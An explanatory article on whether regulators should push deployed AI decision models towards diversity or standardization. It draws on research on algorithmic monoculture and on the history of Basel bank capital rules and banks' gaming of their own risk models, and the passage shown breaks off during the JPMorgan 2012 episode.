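# Should regulators encourage diversity or standardization among deployed AI decision models?

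## What would it mean for AI decision models to be diverse or standardized?

A decision model is one whose output settles or strongly shapes a decision, such as whether an applicant gets a loan or a job interview, whether a fund buys or sells, or how much capital a bank must hold. When many firms in one field rely on AI models for such decisions, their regulator can push them towards the same models and tests, or towards different ones. Bank regulators have faced a version of this choice since the 1990s. Computer scientists and philosophers began studying the AI version later, mostly under the name "algorithmic monoculture".

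Ten lenders that make small business loans could all rent the same AI credit model from one supplier, or they could run ten different models. The shared model would take in an application and return a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within a year, and each lender would approve or refuse the loan based on that number. Both arrangements are plausible. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described AI in credit risk management as at an early stage overall, though some firms already used machine-learning models to pre-screen applicants, score them, price loans and provide for losses. The Bank worried that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit together.

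A field is a monoculture when all or most of its decision-makers rely on the same model or near-copies of it, and a polyculture when they rely on different models. The terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if only one crop is planted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used "monoculture" to mean many decision-makers using one algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to include systems that share components, such as training data. The wider definition is more useful to a regulator because ten lenders that buy differently branded products may still be using nearly identical models.

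An ensemble, a single model that combines the outputs of several others, is a hybrid of standardization and diversity. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe it as a monoculture built out of a polyculture. If all ten lenders used the same ensemble of ten models, an applicant would get the same score from every lender, but someone would still have to build ten different models. They think such an ensemble could do at least as well as the separate models but are unsure whether anyone could assemble it in practice.

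### Where two models can differ

Much current AI is built on foundation models, a term that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Some products built on these models are AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with limited human direction. Agents can, for example, create files, act on the web and delegate tasks to other agents (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, glossary). A lender's agent might ask for missing documents, check the applicant's accounts and then make an offer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that many agents will probably run on a few similar underlying models, because few organizations can afford to build such a model.

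"The same model" can mean several things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines the model with components such as content filters and a user interface. Two lenders can therefore use the same model in different systems.

The lowest is the base model. If lenders A and B build on the same foundation model, both start with its defects. The next is the training data, the past loans from which the model learns to recognise bad borrowers. The objective is what training rewards. A may train its model to predict default within a year, while B may train for profit over the life of the loan, which would favour a borrower who often pays late but always pays. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as loans to restaurants. A lender that uses a language model also writes instructions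 for it, perhaps to treat seasonal income as stable. The last is the cut-off. A might refuse everyone with a PD above 3%, while B might refuse only those above 5%.

A difference in one layer does not make up for sameness in another. Suppose a borrower's true probability of default is 2% and the shared model estimates it at 20%. A and B both refuse the loan, and so would a lender with a cut-off of 10%. Different cut-offs lead to different decisions only for borrowers whose scores fall between them, and they do not correct a badly wrong score.

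Differences higher up can matter a good deal, though. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared components and found that models with common training data reliably failed the same people more often. To their surprise, sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how the model was adapted. Linear probing, which leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple final step on top of it, gave more uniform outcomes than fine-tuning, which changes the foundation model itself.

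Common data matters because models trained on it can share errors that retraining may not fix. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by chance in the training process from errors caused by the data. A lender can hope to escape the first kind by retraining on the same data with a fresh random start. To illustrate the second kind, the paper describes a rare group of qualified applicants missing from the training sample. Every model trained on that sample may reject them, however many times the lenders retrain, because nothing in the data distinguishes these applicants.

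Suppose the group makes up one applicant in 10,000 and the common dataset holds 10,000 past applications. The chance that the dataset contains nobody from the group is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. With 50,000 applications, it is about 0.7%. If each of the ten lenders instead collects its own independent 10,000 applications, the chance that all ten datasets miss the group is about 1 in 22,000. A single pooled dataset of 100,000 would have the same chance of missing the group, but if it included the group, all ten models could learn about it. With separate datasets, three or four of the ten would typically contain nobody from the group. Diverse data therefore protects an applicant who can go from lender to lender, but pooled data may serve that applicant even better if the lenders can agree to pool.

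Lenders' models can also use the same input data. CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) says that Equifax holds data on most American adults and sells reports on them to creditors, employers and housing providers. In a consent order of January 2025, the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, found that a coding error at Equifax had sent inaccurate credit scores to lenders. CPA Practice Advisor's *CFPB Orders Equifax to Pay $15 Million Fine for Improper Investigations* reports that the error affected several hundred thousand consumers. Lenders with unrelated models would all have been exposed to it if they bought the same scores.

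### The ten lenders in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a 1% chance per year of an error bad enough to bring down any lender that relies on it. The expected number of failures among the ten lenders is then 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, whether they share one model or each use a different one.

Sharing a model changes how failures cluster. One shared model has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and its failure affects all ten lenders. With ten independent models, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, but nearly always only one lender is affected. The chance of two or more failing in the same year is about 0.4%, of three or more about 0.01%, and of all ten 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion.

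Whether independent models are safer than a shared one depends on how the damage grows with the number of failures. If nine healthy lenders can take over the customers of the tenth, independent models are much safer, because one failure does little damage but ten at once leave nobody to lend. If a single failure anywhere is already a disaster, the shared model is safer, because the chance of any failure is 1% rather than 9.6%. These figures assume that ten separate models are each as reliable as the shared one, but ten lenders with a tenth of the budget each might build worse models. If each model had a 2% chance of failing, the expected number of failures would double and the chance of at least one would rise to about 18%.

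Real models will mostly fall somewhere between perfect copies and full independence. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A simple way to add this to the example is to split each model's 1% into a common cause, which affects all ten models together (such as a flaw in a foundation model they all use), and a private cause, which affects each model separately.

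| How the ten models relate | Expected failures per year | Chance that at least one lender fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| Half of each model's risk has a common cause | 0.1 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| A tenth of each model's risk has a common cause | 0.1 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Independent models | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

In the last column, models that are nine-tenths independent still all fail together about once in a thousand years, because the common cause alone can make them all fail and the private causes hardly matter. The probability of joint failure is extremely small only if the models are completely independent.

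The table's results depend on its assumption that a common cause makes every lender's model fail at once. The tenth-common row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between any two lenders' failures. The same correlation could also arise if a bad year raised every model's chance of failing without making failure certain. If that yearly chance follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for uncertain probabilities) with the same 1% average, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 4 million instead of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who knows only how strongly pairs of models correlate therefore can't tell how likely all ten are to fail together.

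Bommasani and colleagues measure how far a group of models is from independence by dividing the observed rate at which all of them fail the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently, which is the product of their separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means no more joint failure than chance would produce. For two of the lenders above, the ratio is 100 if they use the same model and about 11 if a tenth of the risk is shared.

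The baseline in that ratio is open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measurement of monoculture depends on what the researcher assumes independence would look like, and on which models and cases the researcher includes. Many models get hard questions wrong without having copied anything from one another. Similarly, a sudden recession could make ten of the lenders' models fail even if they had no components in common, and an observer who took simple independence as the baseline would call that monoculture.

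### A common model and a common yardstick

People use "standardization" for two different policies. A regulator can require a common model, meaning that all ten lenders use the same model or formula. Or it can require a common yardstick, meaning that each lender chooses its own model but all the models are put through the same test. For example, the regulator could run the same 10,000 past applications through each model and compare the predicted defaults with the real ones. AI researchers call such a test a benchmark, which Bengio and colleagues define as a standardized test or metric for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks.

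Lenders that all use the same model move to the top row of the table, but testing their models in the same way need not move them. It is hard to see how a regulator could pursue diversity without a common test, since nobody can tell whether ten models err on the same cases until somebody has run the same cases through all ten. An argument against making every firm use the same model is therefore not an argument against testing every firm's model in the same way, and confusing the two causes a good deal of misunderstanding.

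Testing each model separately, however, does not show whether the models fail on the same cases. If a regulator requires 99% accuracy and checks each model on its own, ten copies of one model can pass just as ten different models can. Cohen and colleagues point out that guarantees of accuracy and fairness usually concern one model, while a person who applies to several lenders faces several models and cares about the chance that all of them get it wrong. To detect such shared errors, the regulator must record each model's result on every case and compare them.

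A shared test can also make the models themselves more alike if enough depends on the score. If a lender could lose its licence for a poor score on those 10,000 applications, for example, every supplier would have a reason to tune its model to them. This effect would be weaker if the test cases were secret or changed often, because they would be harder to tune to than a fixed public set.

### Required capital, with a loan of 100

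Bank capital rules contain both kinds of standardization. Capital is, roughly, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for banks worldwide. Under its *Charter*, the committee's decisions have no legal force, so its standards bind a bank only through national law. In the United States, that means rules written by three federal agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

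The calculation starts from the risk weight, the percentage of an asset's value that counts towards the requirement. At a risk weight of 50%, a loan of 100 to a company counts as 50 of risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum for total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, so the bank needs capital of 4. At a risk weight of 100%, it needs 8. If the borrower repays only 94, the bank loses 6, which capital of 8 would cover but capital of 4 would not. The lower weight is attractive to the bank because capital of 8 then supports 200 of such loans instead of 100.

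Under the standardized approach, the regulator sets the weight and every bank applies the same figures. In countries that allow agency ratings for this purpose, the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* assigns 50% to a company rated between A+ and A− and 100% to one rated between BB+ and BB−. Large companies without a rating generally get 100% too. This is a common model in the full sense, because two banks with the same loan to the same company start from the same requirement. The alternative is an internal model, a risk model that a bank builds itself and uses, with its supervisor's approval, to calculate its required capital. Two banks using internal models can need different amounts of capital for the same loan. Regulators first allowed internal models and later restricted them.

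One of those restrictions, the output floor, requires a bank that uses internal models to calculate its risk-weighted assets by the standardized method as well, and to use a total no lower than 72.5% of the result. The Basel Committee gives comparability between banks as one of the reasons for the floor. In its example, a bank's own approach yields 76 and the standardized method yields 140. Since 72.5% of 140 is 101.5, the bank must use 101.5, which raises its minimum capital from about 6.1 to about 8.1. The total from the bank's own approach could rise by a third without changing that minimum.

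## Why did bank regulators first allow banks' own risk models and then restrict them?

Regulators let banks use their own risk models because the flat risk weights set in 1988 were so crude that banks could profit from the gap between an asset's weight and its actual risk. They restricted these models when tests showed that banks could calculate very different capital requirements for the same assets, and when evidence grew that some banks' models understated risk.

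### From flat weights to banks' own estimates

The first Basel accord (1988) gave every bank the same risk weights: 0% for loans to governments in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), 20% for loans to banks there, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for almost any loan to a company. Large international banks had been running down their capital, and no country wanted to put its own banks at a disadvantage by tightening its rules alone. Common weights solved that problem, and anyone could check a bank's calculations.

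Under the 1988 Basel Accord, a bank needed capital of 8 for a loan of 100 to any company, whether a blue-chip manufacturer or a firm close to bankruptcy. Weaker companies pay more interest, so a bank could raise its return on capital by keeping the weak loans and selling the strong ones. Many banks did this through securitization, packaging loans into bonds for investors.

The 1988 accord dealt mainly with credit risk. When the Committee proposed a standard method for trading losses in 1993, large banks objected that their own models were better because they accounted for how positions offset each other. The Committee conceded, and its 1996 amendment let a bank, with its supervisor's approval, base its market-risk capital on its own estimate of value-at-risk (VaR), the ten-trading-day loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. The bank had to hold capital of at least three times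 its average VaR.

Regulators let banks use their own models but tested them all the same way. A bank with a correct model should lose more than its one-day VaR on two or three of 250 trading days. If this happened on five or more days, the bank's capital multiplier rose, reaching 4 at ten days. The test caught models that were too optimistic, but it didn't detect errors that banks shared because it judged each bank separately.

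Basel II (2004) extended the use of banks' own models to loans, under the internal ratings-based approach. Banks using this approach all estimate their borrowers' probabilities of default (PDs). Those on the "advanced" version also estimate how much they would lose on a default and how much the borrower would owe by then, while those on the "foundation" version take these figures largely from the regulator. The aim was to make capital requirements follow risk closely enough that banks would gain little by choosing assets for their risk weights.

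### The formula for a corporate loan

Basel II did not let banks choose their credit-risk model outright. They supply estimates, and a formula that is the same for everyone converts them into capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets it out. For a corporate loan, the capital K per unit lent is:

K = LGD × [N(x) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

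where x = [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] ÷ √(1 − R)

The underlying idea is that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. N is the standard normal distribution, which turns a threshold into a probability, and G is its inverse. For a loan of 100 with a PD of 0.38%, G(0.38%) is about −2.67, so the company defaults if its assets perform more than 2.67 standard deviations below average.

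R is the asset correlation, the degree to which the company's fortunes follow the wider economy. The formula sets it between 24% for the safest borrowers and 12% for the riskiest, on the reasoning that weak companies tend to fail for reasons of their own:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50))

For this loan, R is about 22%. (R is up to 4 percentage points lower for companies with annual sales under €50 million.) G(0.999), about 3.09, represents an economy so bad that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years. Putting these together gives N(x) = 8.3%, the borrower's chance of default in such a year.

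Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank fails to recover. With an LGD of 45%, the loss in the terrible year is about 3.75. The formula then subtracts 0.17, the loss expected in an ordinary year (0.38% × 45% of 100), because banks are supposed to cover that from interest and provisions. That leaves 3.58.

The rest of the formula adjusts for M, the loan's maturity in years, because a longer loan has more time to deteriorate. The size of the adjustment depends on b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². For a 2.5-year loan, the adjustment multiplies 3.58 by 1.37, which gives capital of 4.89. Multiplying that by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, gives a risk weight of 61%.

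The same calculation at other PDs, with LGD at 45% and M at 2.5 years, gives:

| PD | Default rate in the once-in-a-thousand-years economy | Capital for a loan of 100 | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.0% | 1.57 | 20% |
| 0.10% | 3.4% | 2.37 | 30% |
| 0.19% | 5.4% | 3.41 | 43% |
| 0.38% | 8.3% | 4.89 | 61% |
| 0.76% | 12.3% | 6.66 | 83% |
| 1.00% | 14.0% | 7.39 | 92% |
| 2.00% | 19.0% | 9.19 | 115% |
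| 5.00% | 28.4% | 11.99 | 150% |

Under the 1988 rules, capital would have been 8 in every row. The new curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Doubling the PD from 0.38% to 0.76% raises capital by only 36%. Cutting the PD by 0.19 percentage points, from 0.38% to 0.19%, lowers capital by 1.48. The same cut from 5.00% to 4.81% lowers it by about 0.15, a tenth as much.

So the capital depends most on small differences between low PDs, which are also the hardest to estimate. A bank with 1,000 borrowers at a true PD of 0.38% should expect about four defaults a year. Even if defaults were independent, it would see two or fewer in roughly one year in four, and could honestly conclude that the PD was 0.2% or less. Many years of data help, but companies and lending standards change in the meantime.

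An error in the common part of the formula could leave every bank using it short of capital at the same time, however different their PD estimates were. For example, if the asset correlation for this loan were really 30% and not 22%, the loan would need 7.25 of capital instead of 4.89. The Committee also wanted the capital for a loan to depend on that loan alone, because more elaborate models would have been too much for most banks and supervisors. A bank that lends only to shipping companies therefore needs the same capital for a given loan as a well-diversified bank, and its supervisor has to deal with the difference in risk.

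### One portfolio, many answers

In the financial crisis of 2007–2009, several large banks lost far more on trading than the capital they held based on their VaR models. Regulators responded at first with more modelling. The Basel 2.5 package added stressed VaR, which recalculates VaR using data from a period of turmoil, and an incremental risk charge for defaults and downgrades, both of which banks calculated with internal models.

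The Committee then checked whether banks' models gave similar results. One bank may report lower risk-weighted assets than another because it owns safer assets, because its supervisor is more lenient, or because its model produces lower estimates. Published accounts don't separate these causes. If every bank runs its model on the same assets, differences in the results can't be due to differences in the assets.

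For *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the Basel Committee drew on supervisory data from more than 100 banks and asked 32 large international banks to estimate the credit risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The report found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned, as it should in a risk-based system. The banks also largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed on the level of risk, giving the same borrower different estimates of probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD).

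Those disagreements could move an outlier's capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks fell within a narrower range. A bank with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100 has a ratio of 10%. With the same capital and assets, it would report 12% if its models put risk-weighted assets at 83, and 8% if they put them at 125. The most cautious outlier would thus report about 50% more risk-weighted assets than the most optimistic one. Banks' estimates varied least for companies and most for governments. The Committee thought a shortage of defaults to learn from might be part of the reason.

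The market-risk tests used hypothetical trading portfolios. The first, described in the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, included 15 banks. The second, in June 2013, included 17 banks from nine countries and added more complex trades. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that the capital required for the largest portfolio, which combined all the ordinary test portfolios, ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million across banks. Without the complex trades, the range was €8.6 million to €18.5 million.

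Supervisors caused some of the spread in required capital in the first test, because they could set multipliers above the minimum of 3. Setting every multiplier to 3 cut the standard deviation of required capital from 31% of the mean to 23%. In the second test, doing the same raised it from 26% to 30% for the largest portfolio. This suggests that supervisors had mostly given higher multipliers to banks whose models produced low figures, which partly offset the differences between models.

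Nearly all the variation in the second test therefore came from the models. Among other differences, the banks used different lengths of past data and different ways of combining risks. When the Committee recalculated VaR using the same data period, scaling and percentile method for every bank, the spread fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in the daily profits and losses that each bank had calculated for the portfolio. Banks also differed on how far risks offset each other. In the largest portfolio, their reductions for diversification ranged from 60% to 87%, so if the separate risks added up to 100, one bank would count 40 and another 13.

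The tests measured how much the banks' estimates differed but didn't judge which was right, so the €6.3 million might have been the best estimate. The Basel Committee called some diversity in modelling desirable, since banks that all modelled risk in the same way could add to instability, but it objected to excessive variation. Capital ratios exist partly so that outsiders can compare banks, and that comparison is unreliable if the same portfolio needs three times as much capital at one bank as at another. This argument depends on many people relying on a published number, so it would be weaker for a model that a bank used only to choose its own trades.

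The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes technical rules for banks, now runs such tests regularly. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 countries, all the EU banks with internal models for market risk. It measures spread as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. The average spread for VaR was 14%, unchanged from a year earlier and down from 27% in 2021. At 14%, a bank at the upper quartile reports about a third more risk than one at the lower quartile.

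Banks' results vary more on other measures. The spread for stressed VaR rose from 21% to 27% in a year, and part of that spread arises because banks may choose different stress periods. The spread for the incremental risk charge was 43%, which means the upper quartile was two and a half times the lower. A rough measure of the resulting capital had a spread of 21%.

Some apparent disagreement between banks' models comes from the test itself. Before calculating any risk, the banks have to state what each instrument is worth. For foreign exchange, the spread in those valuations fell from 19% to 3% in one year, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to book currency forwards. A regulator comparing AI models could similarly mistake the effect of a badly worded test question for a difference between models. The falling spread in VaR is also hard to interpret, because either better data or a drift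 towards one way of modelling would produce it.

### The 2017 restrictions

In December 2017 the Committee completed Basel III, its response to the crisis, and restricted banks' use of their own models. Banks could no longer use them for operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and failed systems) or for most shareholdings. For loans to large companies and other banks, they could still estimate PDs but had to use the regulator's LGD. The lowest PD a bank may enter for a company rose from 0.03% to 0.05%. Because the curve is steep at low PDs, this small increase raises the capital required for the safest loans by 36%.

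For trading, the Committee had already decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and to approve models one trading desk at a time. A desk whose model fails its tests must use the standardized approach.

The output floor went further, because it limits the result whatever model a bank uses. A floor makes banks more comparable only if they can't lower it with their own models, and the 2013 tests had shown that an earlier floor didn't meet this condition. Regulators had set that floor under the modelled result for a class of complex credit trades, using a supposedly standardized charge. The charge varied more from bank to bank than any of the modelled measures, because its inputs were the banks' own PDs and LGDs.

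Suppose bank A has lent 1,000 to unrated companies and estimates their PD at 0.38%. Bank B has made the same loans and has lent another 1,000 to unrated companies with a PD of 2%. With the standardized weight at 100% and the formula's weights from the table above, the floor works like this:

| | Internal total | Standardized total | Floor (72.5%) | Total that counts | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
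| Bank A | 612 | 1,000 | 725 | 725 | 58 |
| Bank A, after halving its PD estimate | 427 | 1,000 | 725 | 725 | 58 |
| Bank B | 1,760 | 2,000 | 1,450 | 1,760 | 141 |
| Bank B, after halving the lower PD estimate | 1,575 | 2,000 | 1,450 | 1,575 | 126 |

Without the floor, bank A would need capital of 49, or 34 after halving its estimate. With it, A needs 58 and gains nothing from a lower PD. Bank B still saves 15 by halving the same PD on the same loans, because the floor applies to the bank's total and B's riskier loans keep that total above it. The floor thus removes the reward for optimistic estimates at some banks and leaves it in place at others. (Basel III also cut the regulator's LGD for unsecured loans to non-financial companies from 45% to 40%. That lowers the internal totals by a ninth but leaves the pattern unchanged.)

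The floor also partly brings back a problem with the 1988 weights. While the floor binds, bank A needs 5.8 of capital for each further 100 it lends to an unrated company, whether the borrower's PD is 0.05% or 5%. The bank therefore again has a reason to prefer the riskier loan, which pays more interest. The Committee accepted this drawback to limit how far any model could reduce capital requirements, and it kept the models in use so that requirements would still respond to risk at banks above the floor.

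### The rules at the end of 2026

American regulators want to go further. On 19 March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed to drop internal models for credit and operational risk and to keep them for market risk, subject to approval for each trading desk. The proposal replaces a 2023 version that would have sharply raised large banks' capital requirements. The largest US banks now calculate their requirement with both internal models and standardized weights and must meet the stricter result, so a model can only raise their requirement above the standardized one. Under the proposal they would make a single calculation, with a five-year transition, according to Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investment newsletter.

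Regulators have good reason to treat trading and lending differently. A trading desk produces about 250 daily results a year, enough to expose a bad VaR model fairly soon. A bank's loan book produces one loss figure a year, and the capital formula concerns a loss that should occur once in a thousand years, so supervisors cannot check it directly. Regulators can more easily let firms choose their own models where outcomes arrive quickly enough to show which ones are wrong.

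An output floor would have little effect under the US plan. The 2023 version included a floor of 72.5% of the standardized result, but once credit and operational risk have standard weights, only the market-risk models can bring a bank's total below that result. Whatever the final text says about a floor, most of the standardization would come from removing the credit and operational risk models.

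A regulator that writes a common model can also loosen requirements for thousands of banks at once. A companion proposal revises the standardized weights for other US banks, and Gayed cites the agencies' estimate that it would lower core capital requirements by 7.1% for institutions with less than $100 billion in assets.

The US rules are not yet final. In May, Bautzer and Wilkes pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the proposal had no implementation deadline, which made it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work. EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) that on 1 December the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalize the rules. Gayed says its Board is due to vote on 10 December.

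The EU and the UK are keeping internal models for credit risk and adding the floor. The EBA describes its yearly tests as part of a wider effort to "repair" the internal-ratings models. The EU's floor started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. The UK's version of the package takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its floor is also due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Both have postponed the new rules for market-risk models.

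The EU has also softened its floor in a way that recalls the failure in the 2013 tests. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use a standardized weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company if the bank itself estimates the company's PD at 0.5% or less. Bank A's loans would qualify, so its standardized total would fall from 1,000 to 650 and its floor, even at the full 72.5%, from 725 to 471. Its own total of 612 would then be above the floor, so its required capital would return to 49.

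## Did banks bend their own models to lower their capital?

Banks probably did manipulate their models to lower their capital requirements, though some of what looks like manipulation may have been honest error. The Basel Committee's 2013 tests showed only that banks gave different estimates for the same assets, which can also happen when banks model honestly. If banks were manipulating their models, estimates should be lower where a low estimate saves capital, and lowest at the banks that most need to save it. Four studies looked for this pattern in different data, and all four found it.

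### One borrower under two rules

Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 was close to an experiment. A large bank that wanted to use internal models had to divide its loans into portfolios, such as loans to small firms or to one industry, and get its supervisor to approve the models for each. Supervisors reviewed the applications in turn and withheld approval from models that did not satisfy them. For up to five years, a bank could therefore have some loans under internal models and the rest under the standardized approach. It estimated a PD for every borrower, but the PD affected its capital only for loans under internal models.

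Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the two groups of loans from 2008 to 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 had applied to use internal models. Their most telling comparison covers companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under each regime. Both banks were forecasting the same event, because a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all of a company's loans. Yet the PDs used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than the other PDs. For a company with the median PD of 0.38%, closing that gap would raise the required capital by about 12.5% to 17.5%.

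To tell which bank was right, we have to compare the estimates with actual defaults. For loans under the standardized approach, the average PD was 2.6% and about 2.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Under internal models, the average PD was 1.8% and 2.6% defaulted. The internal-model PDs were too low in all five years, through a recession and a recovery. The internal models ranked borrowers by risk slightly better than the models still awaiting approval, but their PDs were too low across the whole ranking.

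Behn and colleagues then sorted the loans under internal models into four equal groups by reported PD and worked out the capital that actual default rates would have required:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital for an unsecured 100, from reported PDs | Capital from actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
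| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

For the unsecured part of all these loans, the difference totaled €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital the banks had to hold against that part. The group with the lowest PDs accounted for €24.4 billion of the difference.

The €34.7 billion probably overstates what the banks gained by deliberately lowering their estimates. When loans are sorted by estimated PD, accidental underestimates collect in the first row, so PDs there would look too low even if the errors were random. But random error alone doesn't explain the pattern, because it would also have made PDs in the last row look too high, and they were too low there as well.

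Interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the risk. The register doesn't record rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment schedules and company accounts. The average was 8.8% for loans under internal models and 7.9% for the others. Loans under internal models had higher rates even when the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that really thought a company was unusually safe would normally charge it less. But they could infer rates for only about 4% of the loans, and rates also depend on things like how hard the borrower bargains, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from defaults.

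### Why the old loans kept their PDs

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in existing borrowers' PDs on the day their portfolio switched to the new rules. Cutting PDs then would have been the simplest way to game the rules, but a supervisor could easily have spotted a sudden drop across a whole portfolio.

Banks' internal models underestimated defaults by more on loans made in the 12 months after the reform than on loans made in the 12 months before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans still under the standardized approach showed no such difference.

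Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Banks had developed their models on loans from a time when a PD had no effect on capital. Some of the inputs were judgements, for example about the quality of a company's management, which a supervisor can hardly check. Before the reform, a loan officer with doubts about the management had no capital-related reason to leave them out. Afterwards, leaving them out saved the bank capital. The approved model could stay exactly the same and still become less accurate, because the information going into it had changed. (This is the researchers' interpretation. They had data on loans, not on loan officers.)

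PDs on new loans could also come out too low without any bank manipulating its estimates. Suppose a company's true PD is 0.5%, and three banks, using their models in good faith, estimate it at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and is likely to win the loan. The register then records a PD of 0.3%. Behn and colleagues can't rule out this "winner's curse", but it fits badly with the interest rates, since a bank that won loans because its estimates were too low should have charged less.

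They also doubt that models built by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too. A bank using a supervisor's model can't choose the method, but it still controls many of the inputs.

### Could it have been honest error?

Honest error is easier to look for in trading than in lending, because trading results arrive every day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports by large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. They counted exceptions, or days when a bank lost more than its reported VaR. A correct model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter.

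The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Their overall average of 0.54 looks fine, but they seem to have overstated their trading risk in calm years. They may have been less cautious than these figures suggest, because Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that many banks tested their VaR against profits that included fees and commissions, which can hide a trading loss and let a flawed model pass.

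When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the average number. Begley and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor the crisis as a whole explains the result. The result could still have an innocent explanation if a shock to a particular bank both reduced its capital and made its model out of date.

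Researchers tested this using the Basel threshold of five exceptions a year, which brings a higher capital multiplier and closer scrutiny. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank that already has five has less to lose from another. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some difference would be natural, since market turbulence lasts and exceptions cluster, but it is hard to see why model quality would fall that sharply between four exceptions and five.

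A later study by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova suggests how banks may have bent their models. A bank has to choose the simulation method, holding period and length of past data for its VaR model, and these choices led to systematic differences in reported risk. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible on its own, which makes this kind of gaming hard to distinguish from ordinary modelling.

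### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

Studies of this kind can't show what people inside a bank were thinking, but a US Senate investigation into JPMorgan Chase had access to its emails and memos. In late 2011, the bank's management told its Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Much of the office's total came from a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to regulators from Carl Levin, who chaired the investigation, describes what followed. Traders estimated that selling enough of the positions would cost $400 million to $516 million. The head of the office asked whether they could avoid a "fire sale", and the traders bought new positions meant to offset the old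 ones. Between January and March 2012, the portfolio tripled from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

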